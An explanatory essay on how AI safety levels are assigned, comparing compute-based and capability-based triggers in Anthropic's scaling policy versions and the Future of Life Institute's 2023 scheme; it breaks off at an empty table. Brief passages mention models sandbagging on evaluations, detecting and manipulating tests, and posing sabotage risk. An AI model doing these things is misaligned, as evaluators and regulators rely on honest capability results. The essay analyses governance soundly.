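# Capability Triggers and Hardware Triggers for Assigning AI Safety Levels

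## Safety levels, and the two ways to assign them

Developers and regulators assign AI models to safety levels, which determine the safeguards or legal duties that apply to each model. Company policies, statutes and policy proposals all use such levels, sometimes calling them "tiers" or "categories". Most assign a model based on what it can do, how much computation went into training it, or both. These two measurements can put the same model in different levels, in which case the choice of rule determines which safeguards apply.

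### The borrowing from biology

US laboratories that handle dangerous organisms work under four biosafety levels. At level 1, researchers can work at an open bench as long as their hands are clean. Researchers handling viruses such as Ebola work at level 4, in sealed suits or at sealed cabinets. In September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, based its AI safety levels loosely on this system. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

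Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) assigned level 1 to any model that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018, and attached no duties to that level. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous ability, such as one that gives bioweapon information a search engine couldn't provide, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed even a low level of ability to act on its own.

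The duties grow with the level. At level 2, Anthropic promised to publish a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and limits), train the model to refuse harmful requests, and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from opportunistic thieves. At level 3, security must be strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to get the weights, and the company may not release the model until experts have searched it thoroughly for catastrophic risks and found none.

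*Safety Standards*, a 2023 post on the internet forum LessWrong, gives examples of other kinds of duties. The first is for an AI system that could copy itself and pay its own computing bills. Its developer would have to spend at least 5% of the training cost on security audits, over one month, before deploying it. Other duties in the post are bans that end when a condition is met. A developer might have to withhold the weights until a paid outside team has looked for hazards and found none, or delay any training run ten times larger until a regulator accepts the developer's argument that the present system is safe.

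The analogy with biology fails at the top of the scale, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that researchers can already study, whereas the upper AI levels describe systems that nobody has built. Anthropic therefore defined only levels 2 and 3 in detail in 2023 and promised to define level 4 before training a level-3 model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, narrows the levels further, to safeguards that the company already maintains, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

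### Why a level needs a trigger

A trigger is the condition that puts a list of duties into effect. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the political case for setting triggers in advance: people who disagree about whether major AI risks are imminent can still agree that certain situations would call for certain protections. A trigger also lets developers work out which protections they need to have ready, and by when.

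In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue that setting levels in advance forces a company to name the risks it would consider unacceptable and commit to a response. They also expect the pressure to cut corners to be worst around the most capable systems, where competition and danger are greatest. A company that waits until a model is finished to set its level will make that decision under pressure from rivals.

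### Capability triggers and hardware triggers

*Safety Standards* distinguishes direct evaluations of what a system can do from proxies for those evaluations. A capability trigger uses direct evaluation. The post defines a capability as any behaviour that a system shows, or that somebody with a given budget, unrestricted access and the freedom to connect other software could get out of it. A chatbot behind a filter that blocks slanderous poems still counts as able to write them, since removing the filter would cost little. So a safeguard that an attacker could cheaply remove does not lower the model's level.

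The dangerous capabilities listed in the post include beating all human entrants in a hacking competition and helping an average but motivated undergraduate make a bioweapon. The list also includes situational awareness, which is how well a system understands that its developers are training and testing it.

The first proxy the post lists is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The others are training cost, scores on general benchmarks, and the known abilities of weaker models. A hardware trigger is a trigger set on training compute, or occasionally on the computation used to run a model. The post argues for proxies because testing abilities directly is expensive. Once a strong model is on sale, a whole industry will try to get useful biotechnology out of it, and no team of testers can match that effort before release. A regulator could instead plot the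 abilities eventually found in earlier models against their training compute, and use the trend to estimate the next model's likely abilities.

The two kinds of trigger can be combined. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants safety levels written into binding law, proposed that either kind should be enough to assign a level. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) propose using compute as a first filter and relying mostly on capability tests to choose safeguards.

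### How to count the operations

The term "hardware trigger" is misleading because such a trigger is nearly always based on a count of operations, regardless of the type of chip that carried them out. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of such steps a machine can perform each second. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with the A100, an Nvidia processor rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, required reports on large computing clusters according to their capacity per second, and separately on models according to their total training operations. Only the model rule is a hardware trigger in the sense used here.

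For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For every token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at a cost of about four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these the formula takes only the parameters in use.)

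Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That much computation would take about 200,000 A100 processors a week at their rated speed, and more processors in practice, because chips in a large training run fall well short of that speed. It is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US order.

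The formula covers only pre-training, the long run in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. It also leaves out the computation used to generate synthetic training data with other models, and any experimental or failed runs that the developer threw away. Finally, it excludes inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, so the count stays the same when a model gets better answers by working longer on each question.

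Whether a legal count of compute should include these extras is disputed. A recital in the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage before the articles, includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. Heim and Koessler advised against this in 2024. Fine-tuning then usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training, with 14% the largest share they knew of for a large model, and downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Their case for ignoring the extras relied on how little compute they used, and it is much weaker now that developers use long reinforcement learning to train models to reason. By mid-2025, Caputo and colleagues counted reasoning models among the systems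 whose final abilities are hard to forecast from compute, data and design.

### How to test for a capability

No similar formula measures a capability. Testers rely on four main methods, and the cheapest is a benchmark, a fixed list of problems with known answers. Benchmark scores can be compared between models, but they show only what a model knows. Agent tasks come closer to testing what it can do. The tester gives the model tools and a goal, such as setting up a copy of itself on a new server, and records how often it succeeds. Anthropic set its 2023 trigger for autonomous replication at a 50% success rate across a list of such tasks.

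In expert red-teaming, specialists in a field such as virology or hacking probe the model freely and judge how much real help it gives. This goes deeper than a benchmark but is harder to repeat. A human uplift trial measures the most relevant quantity directly. One group attempts a task with the model's help, another attempts it with only, say, an internet search, and the difference between their results is the uplift. These trials need volunteers, supervision and time, and those for biological weapons can only use harmless stand-ins for the real task.

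A test result is also only as reliable as the tester's elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Anthropic's 2023 definition allowed for this by placing a model at level 3 if it had a listed ability at once, or could acquire it through extra work costing less than 1% of its training. But Anthropic acknowledged in its review of the policy's first year, which is still on the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that some tests had omitted basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but the omissions support the warning from Caputo and colleagues that capability tests give a lower bound. A model that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails may have it too if the testers did not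 try hard enough.

### Misses, false alarms and four questions

A trigger can miss, assigning a dangerous model too low a level, or raise a false alarm, assigning a harmless model too high a level. Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Caputo and colleagues would deliberately accept some extra false alarms by adding a safety buffer that puts borderline models in the higher tier, with wider buffers as the danger grows. The harm from a false alarm depends on the duty it triggers. An unnecessary notification means some paperwork for a large company, while an unnecessary ban on release could mean losing the product. Heim and Koessler therefore advise tying crude measures to duties that impose little burden, and letting a developer drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

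Triggers can differ in when they can be measured, who can measure them, how closely they track danger, and how easily a developer can game them.

Some duties come too late if they apply only once the model is finished. Thieves can steal weights during training, for example, so security has to be in place before it starts. Developers can calculate a run's compute in advance from the planned size of the model and its data, and they have good reason to, with millions of dollars at stake. They can test capabilities only once the model is at least partly trained. Developers test unfinished versions at intervals during training, but the final system may be more capable than those results suggest, and Heim and Koessler judged forecasts made before training to be still highly unreliable. Capabilities can also grow after release as users find better tools and prompts, so Caputo and colleagues want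 regulators and developers to consider retesting released models.

Outsiders can check a hardware trigger more easily than a capability trigger. A cloud company that rents out processors can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. To confirm a capability, an outsider needs access to the model and the skill to test it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler doubted that regulators had that skill or that a mature industry of independent testers existed. To make up for this, *Safety Standards* suggests that a regulator could pay bounties to auditors who draw out a dangerous ability, and fine a developer that skipped the required checks on a model later found to have one.

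A capability trigger is more closely tied to danger than a hardware trigger is. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, the measure of its errors in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. A hardware trigger depends on all three of these links, and each is imprecise. Better algorithms make compute a less reliable guide to risk every year, because they let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. A capability trigger depends only on the link between capabilities and risk. That link is imprecise too, because the harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it, how well society can defend itself, and whether the model helps defenders more than attackers.

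The strongest argument for using a raw count of operations seems to be that it is hard to game. If a developer cuts compute to stay under a threshold without changing the model's design or training method, it gets a weaker model, which largely defeats the purpose of evading the threshold. Developers can still dispute which training runs and synthetic data belong in the total. Capability tests are much easier to game. A company can choose tests that suit it, or train a model to score badly on them while keeping the underlying skill. The model may even underperform strategically on its own, which is known as sandbagging. Anthropic now declines to give guarantees about a technology that may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

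When the evidence leaves room for judgement, a developer that grades its own models can fail to recognise that one has reached a threshold even if it falsifies no scores, so deliberate cheating may not be the main worry. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite partly on the grounds that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that its models had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause.

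## The Future of Life Institute's 2023 scheme: either trigger is enough

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* includes a short table with columns for a "hardware trigger" and a "capabilities trigger". The institute released it on 30 October 2023, two days before an international summit on AI in the UK. It adopted the levels that Anthropic had announced six weeks earlier, including the abbreviation ASL (AI safety level), added compute thresholds to the upper two, and proposed that governments enforce the whole scheme by law.

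| Level | Hardware trigger | Capability trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None | Negligible potential for harm, as with a chess program or a 2018 language model | None | None |
| ASL-2 | None | Potential for minor harm: early signs of dangerous ability, such as bioweapon instructions that are unreliable or no better than a search engine's | Register with the developer's national authority | Pass safety audits by the authorities of every country where people can use the model |
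| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Potential for major harm: a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than search engines or textbooks create, or a low level of autonomous ability, or membership of the EU's class of "very capable foundation models" | Get the national authority's approval for a safety plan | Get those countries' authorities to approve a calculation that keeps the risk of major harm below a permitted level |
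| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Potential to enable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at every economically valuable mental task | Get an international agency's approval for a safety plan | Get the agency to certify a formal proof of safety |

To register an ASL-2 model, a developer hands over its training plan, including the data, model design and compute, and later reports any incidents. Auditors check the developer's security against model theft and test the model from the outside and with access to its internals. At ASL-3, the developer must also quantify the risk, as aircraft and nuclear engineers do when they calculate the probability of different kinds of accident. The institute wanted these figures to account for deliberate attacks on the system. As with new drugs in the US, the burden is on the developer to convince government-appointed experts.

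The proof at ASL-4 has to cover security, controllability, alignment with human values, resistance to malicious use, and a kill-switch that nobody can remove. Formal verification is a mathematical demonstration that a program meets a written specification. Engineers can do this for some small, critical programs, but nobody knows how to write "alignment with human values" as such a specification. Anthropic (2023) thought that even affirmative evidence of a model's safety, which is much weaker than proof, was generally out of reach. In practice, ASL-4 would have been a ban until such proofs became possible.

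From ASL-2 upwards, developers would also be liable for harm their models contribute to, including harm from modified versions and from weights stolen by hackers. Until governments had enacted these rules, the institute wanted an immediate pause on every system that fell short of the standards.

### How the two columns combine

In a note below the table, the institute specified that a level applies if either of its triggers does. The rule amounts to taking a maximum:

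safety level = the higher of (level by compute, level by capability)

A model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP is placed at ASL-3 on compute alone, and one trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP at ASL-4. Below 10²⁶ FLOP, compute doesn't affect the level. A model gets the higher of the levels set by its compute and its capabilities. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore at ASL-3 even if it shows no dangerous ability in any test, and its developer must still give the authorities a safety plan. A model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP is also at ASL-3 if it substantially helps with a bioweapon. This rule makes it less likely that a dangerous model is missed, but it produces more false alarms.

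Before training, a developer can use only the compute column to find out whether it needs an approved plan. The capability column later covers models that fell below the compute threshold. The institute did not say what should happen if a model below 10²⁶ FLOP turns out, halfway through training, to have ASL-3 abilities but no approved plan. Anthropic's plan for its own version of this case was to lock down access to the weights immediately and have its executives decide whether to delete them.

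The institute also didn't explain why the two lowest levels have no compute threshold. ASL-1 doesn't need one, because a model belongs there unless something puts it higher. At ASL-2 the only duty before training is registration, which a developer can complete late without doing much damage, so knowing the amount of compute in advance is less useful. Compute would probably also sort models badly at that scale, because a threshold low enough to catch every model with early signs of dangerous ability would include many translation and image systems that have none.

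Without that line, though, only a finding about a model's abilities can move it out of ASL-1 if it falls below 10²⁶ FLOP, and ASL-1 requires no registration or audits. A developer that believes its own model is harmless would never have to show it to anyone who might disagree. A low compute line with a light duty attached, like the first filter that Heim and Koessler later proposed, would have closed this gap.

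### Moving the compute lines

As algorithms improve, more dangerous models fall below a fixed compute trigger every year. The institute wanted an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to have the power to update these triggers, for example by lowering them.

If the number of operations needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the agency would have to lower the ASL-3 line from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two to keep covering models with the same abilities. The second cut would put the line below the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so GPT-4 would move up to ASL-3 without becoming more capable. Because an operation count does not distinguish efficient new models from inefficient old ones, each cut would also reclassify some old models unless the agency exempted them,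 and the policy contains no exemptions.

The wording also allows the thresholds to be raised. A later proposal, *Keep the Future Human*, explicitly lets its agency lower a limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that seems safe, for example because developers can offer provable guarantees.

No agency with these powers exists. Until one does, the institute wanted ASL-4 systems to require approval from the UN Security Council, which would give China, France, Russia, the UK and the US each a veto over the world's largest models. It proposed no interim way to update the thresholds, so they would stay the same while algorithms improved.

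### Three models in the two columns

GPT-4 falls well short of both lines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of training runs, estimates from OpenAI's hardware and the length of the run that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a fifth of the ASL-3 line. GPT-4's level therefore depends on the capability column. In September 2023, Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2 and said that the other leading language models of the time, which included GPT-4, probably belonged there too. At that level, OpenAI would have had to register GPT-4 and open it to auditors.

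The phrase "very capable foundation models" in the table makes this result uncertain. It named a class in a draft of the EU's AI Act, but the final law has no class of that name. The nearest equivalent is the class of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the phrase covers that class, GPT-4 moves up to ASL-3, and the capability column effectively adds a compute threshold ten times lower than the scheme's official one.

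Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is above the ASL-3 compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run Epoch AI knows of. The estimate relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI considers often vague, but it would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to fall to the threshold. Under the scheme, xAI would therefore have needed an approved plan before starting the run, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million.

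The capability column is much harder to fill in from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which came out the same month as Grok 4, gave xAI an F for risk assessment. The grade is for the company's practices, so it is no evidence that Grok 4 is dangerous, but it suggests that the public had little reliable testing to go on. This lack of information matters less under the either-or rule than under a pure capability trigger, because the operation count has already put Grok 4 at ASL-3, and a test result could change its level only by showing that it has the potential to enable AGI.

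Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a model meets even the compute trigger. Epoch AI guesses that Anthropic used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Claude Opus 4, a range with the ASL-3 threshold in the middle. A regulator working under the institute's policy would be better able to tell, because developers report their compute when they register a model at ASL-2.

A training run just above 10²⁷ FLOP is assigned ASL-4 before anyone has tested the model. Such runs looked remote in 2023, when no known model had reached even 10²⁶ FLOP, but they are now feasible at a single site. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. If the whole site worked on one model, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. Lee expected another Microsoft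 site, in Wisconsin, to do over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach the ASL-4 threshold in about a week.

Companies may have the capacity for a 10²⁷ run before they are willing to commit to one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that such a run takes at least 200,000 processors, which a company also needs for its customers and experiments. Still, Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it grows tenfold, enough to go from the lower threshold to the higher one, in roughly 17 months. Developers who had produced a risk calculation that a regulator might accept would have had that long to produce a proof, which nobody can write.

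Claude Mythos Preview may show how the capability triggers would apply to a model of this size. Some outsiders guess that it took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. Anthropic writes in the system card that a large increase in capabilities led it to withhold the model from general release and give it only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. This looks like the potential for major harm, which would make the model ASL-3. It is unclear whether the model also has the potential to enable AGI, "alone or in combination with other available techniques". At 10²⁷ FLOP, the compute trigger would put it at ASL-4 either way.

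### The scorecard: binding rules against a voluntary policy

The same document includes a scorecard, in which the institute marked 17 proposals against 12 criteria. They range from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "AI Succession", with no ticks, to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development, with all 12. Anthropic's first policy gets five ticks, for proposing specific safety measures, making no exception for open-source, language or military models, and not calling for AI to replace humanity. It gets a cross on every criterion for binding regulation: registration, third-party audits, the burden of proof, numerical limits on risk, liability and limits on compute. The seventh cross is for the lack of an international regulator.

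The Future of Life Institute gave its own policy 11 ticks, but it chose the criteria, and a company policy was bound to score badly because a company cannot write liability law or set up a regulator. The accompanying text offers a more useful comparison. There the institute complains that Anthropic's policy lets development continue for as long as companies consider it safe. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic had committed to pausing whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. But Anthropic would judge for itself when that had happened, and it could rewrite the policy. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment, in an update that Williams and Freund call the policy's most significant yet. The institute was right to doubt that a voluntary promise would last under competition, though its own scheme has not bound anyone either, because no legislature has enacted it.

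The only cross in the institute's own row is for limits on compute. A hardware trigger is formally different from a limit, because a developer can use any amount of computation it can justify. But there is little practical difference between the two when a developer must prove safety to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Vague abilities and no appeal

The capability column is the weaker half of the table. The institute copied the wording for ASL-2 and most of ASL-3 almost unchanged from the short summary in which Anthropic announced its policy. Phrases such as "substantially increase the risk" and "low-level autonomous capabilities" were tolerable in that summary because a longer document gave the details. The longer document listed five sample tasks for autonomy, including building a simple worm that spreads across undefended machines. A task counted towards the 50% threshold if the model succeeded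 once in ten tries, using about $1,000 of computation per try. The misuse tests were much less developed, and Anthropic expected to replace the sample tasks, but two testers could still have run those tasks on the same model and compared results.

The institute adopted the phrases without providing tests for applying them. It didn't say who decides which abilities a model has, or how hard that person must try to draw them out. Developers bear the burden of proving that a model meets the requirements of its level, but somebody has to choose the level first. A company with $490 million invested in a model would dispute the word "substantially" in court, and a judge would have little guidance on how to interpret it.

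The ASL-4 trigger has the loosest wording. Anthropic had left that level undefined, so the institute wrote its own trigger. Almost any strong general-purpose model has some potential to contribute to AGI when combined with other techniques, so a strict regulator could have put GPT-4 at ASL-4, while a lenient one could wait until AGI had practically arrived. In 2025 the institute moved to new risk tiers, which it bases on the capabilities of AI systems.

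The compute column, by contrast, is precise, apart from the question of which operations to count, but a developer has no way to contest the result. Under its own scheme, Anthropic could replace a test that proved too cautious, and could move a model down a level if society's defences improved. Under the institute's policy, the agency could change a compute threshold for everyone, but nobody could exempt a single model from it.

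Developers of video generators might want to appeal. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 each took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A successor trained with ten times as much compute would be at ASL-3 even if it had no knowledge useful for making a bioweapon. As training runs grow, more developers will face the same choice. Extrapolating from current trends, Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

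The lack of an appeal is probably bearable at ASL-3. The maker of a harmless video generator could submit a calculation showing a very low risk of major harm, and the authorities could approve it. The model would keep its level, and the developer would face some delay and paperwork. At ASL-4, the developer would instead need a formal proof that the model is aligned with human values, which is no easier to write for a harmless model than for a dangerous one.

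## Anthropic's policy: capabilities set the level, compute sets the testing schedule

The Future of Life Institute let either compute or capabilities raise a model's level. Anthropic, whose levels the institute had borrowed, used compute only to schedule tests. Around the time of the UK summit in 2023, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as having two parts: if-then rules that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and tests for those capabilities at regular intervals as compute grows. A large increase in compute obliged the company to test a model, but only the results could raise the model's level. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023 and dropped the compute schedule in the fifth.

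### A test after every fourfold increase

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to test for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the training compute a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques. To estimate it, a developer can plot how the loss of models trained the old way falls as compute rises, then find the point on that curve that matches the new model's loss. Suppose a new model takes twice as many operations to train as its predecessor, but the old method would have needed five times the predecessor's operations to reach the new model's loss. Effective compute has then grown fivefold and a test is due, although the raw operation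 count has only doubled.

Unlike the institute's fixed thresholds, this schedule adjusts automatically as algorithms improve, because any new method that lowers the loss counts as extra compute. But outsiders can no longer check the effective compute figure, since they can't see the loss or the curve for older models. Effective compute is a rough measure of capability in units of compute. It is probably accurate enough for a schedule, since a moderate error only makes a test somewhat early or late.

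### Why four: the interval and the buffer

Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached dangerous capabilities, and aimed for a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute between the warning and those capabilities. Its only stated reason for the fourfold testing interval is that the interval had to be smaller than the buffer.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 6 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP. With a sixfold buffer, the tests start to give warnings at 10²⁶. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below that point and finds nothing, so the next test comes at almost 4 × 10²⁶. That test gives a warning, and the model can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it is dangerous. In general:

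worst-case margin at the first warning = buffer ÷ interval = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

The margin lets training continue while testers finish their work, which can take weeks. With an eightfold interval, training compute could reach almost 8 × 10²⁶, well past the danger point, before the model was tested again after a clean result. For higher levels, Anthropic considered testing at every doubling, which would have raised the margin to three.

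The calculation works only if testers know how far a test result is from real danger, and Anthropic's testers did not know this. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was small as long as capabilities rose smoothly with scale, but a capability that appears suddenly could use up the buffer between two tests.

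If a test indicated that a model might be close to the next level, Anthropic could continue training only with that level's security measures in place. Otherwise it had to pause until the safeguards were ready or, if it found that the test had been too cautious, until it had updated the policy. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it planned to stop supplying the model to new customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

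### Version 2.0: Anthropic has to rule the danger out

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic kept the fourfold increase in effective compute as one of two ways for a model to count as "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. The other is six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting methods. Anthropic measured these gains in calendar time because it had no way to convert them into effective compute. Version 1.0 already required testing every three months, but that interval had pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them, and they had finished one round three days late.

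Either condition triggered a comprehensive assessment, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. Anthropic also changed how it measured effective compute, and planned to track performance on tasks, such as coding and science, that are relevant to the dangerous capabilities. It called this an open research question and reserved the right to switch to another metric.

The six-month rule probably mattered more than the fourfold rule ordinarily. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule applies first. The fourfold rule would still have triggered testing after a single large jump in effective compute.

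Other companies chose different intervals. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A sixfold interval would have used up Anthropic's entire original buffer. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Some companies commit to regular testing without giving a compute interval. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares such policies. METR advised Anthropic on the first version of its policy, under its earlier name ARC Evals, so it isn't a detached observer of that policy.

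Anthropic no longer promised a particular buffer, because it judged the science of testing too immature to support one. It also redefined "ASL" from a class of models to a set of safeguards, split into a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft. A model could need the higher level of one standard but not the other.

The most important change was to the burden of proof. Under version 1.0, a model moved up when it passed a test that Anthropic had specified in advance. To keep a model at ASL-2 under version 2.0, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below each capability threshold. The company had to map the likely attackers and routes to harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful help from it, including from versions of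 the model without safety training. Testers also had to forecast how far scores would rise before the next round of testing.

If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In a footnote, it predicted there might be a substantial period when it couldn't show that models were close to a threshold but couldn't rule out the risk either.

This version also used effective compute to limit training. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic didn't yet have, the company promised not to train another model with equal or greater capabilities, which it defined as equal or greater effective compute. A finding about capabilities triggered the limit, and effective compute only determined whether the next model fell under it.

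### Claude Opus 4: a higher level without a positive finding

Anthropic first used a higher level on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. A model crosses the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 could do this. It activated the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule the capability out as it had for earlier models.

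One of the tests was a human uplift trial, which Anthropic described in the model's system card. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon, and graders scored the plans. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average (±13 points). Those who could also use Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 42% (±11 points), and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (±13 points). Scores were about 2.5 times the internet-only average with Opus 4 and 1.7 times with Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2.

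Opus 4 clearly helped, but at the extremes of the stated margins, the improvement could be as small as 1.3-fold or as large as sixfold. The trial also measured written plans, and a good plan is still far from a working weapon. The phrase "significantly help" doesn't specify where in that range the threshold lies, so Anthropic understandably couldn't give a firm answer either way.

The "cannot rule out" rule makes the level depend partly on the quality of the evidence. Two equally capable models can get different levels if tests rule out a dangerous capability in only one of them. The rule should reduce misses, because a developer doesn't have to wait for proof that a model is dangerous, which might come only after an attack. It should also produce more false alarms, and Opus 4 may have been one.

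The rule also improves the incentives for testing. If a model moved up a level only when a test found a capability, developers would benefit from weak tests. Under this rule the developer has to show that the capability is absent to stay at the lower level. Weak tests can't show that, so the developer has a commercial reason to pay for better ones. Someone still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made that decision.

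Anthropic faced a similar question about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, this time over a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It determined that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so the practical difference was probably small. But the rule leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion, because the company can acknowledge growing doubt and still conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold.

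### Version 3.0: no compute schedule and a conditional pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. It kept capability thresholds, promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and left the final decision with the same two people. The new version no longer defines higher safety levels in advance. For future capabilities, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for example that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models.

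Anthropic has dropped both the fourfold rule and the six-month rule. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those already covered. Outsiders get more to read than they did under the old schedule, which mostly governed internal work. But "significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, so Anthropic has more discretion over when a new analysis is due.

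Anthropic also replaced its pledge to pause with narrower commitments. It will delay development or deployment in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will wait until it has one or loses its lead.
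- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and could leave the world less safe. That may well be right, but it means that whether a model requires a delay depends on what other companies have built as well as on the model's capabilities. The same model could require a delay one month and not the next. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

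Anthropic can now justify going ahead with a model partly on the grounds that other systems pose the risk anyway. If this reasoning plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic measured a model's risk against a world without other companies' language models, to avoid a race to the bottom, and wrote that a competitor's dangerous model wouldn't make its own acceptable.

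### CB-1, CB-2 and the current thresholds

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | Condition | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
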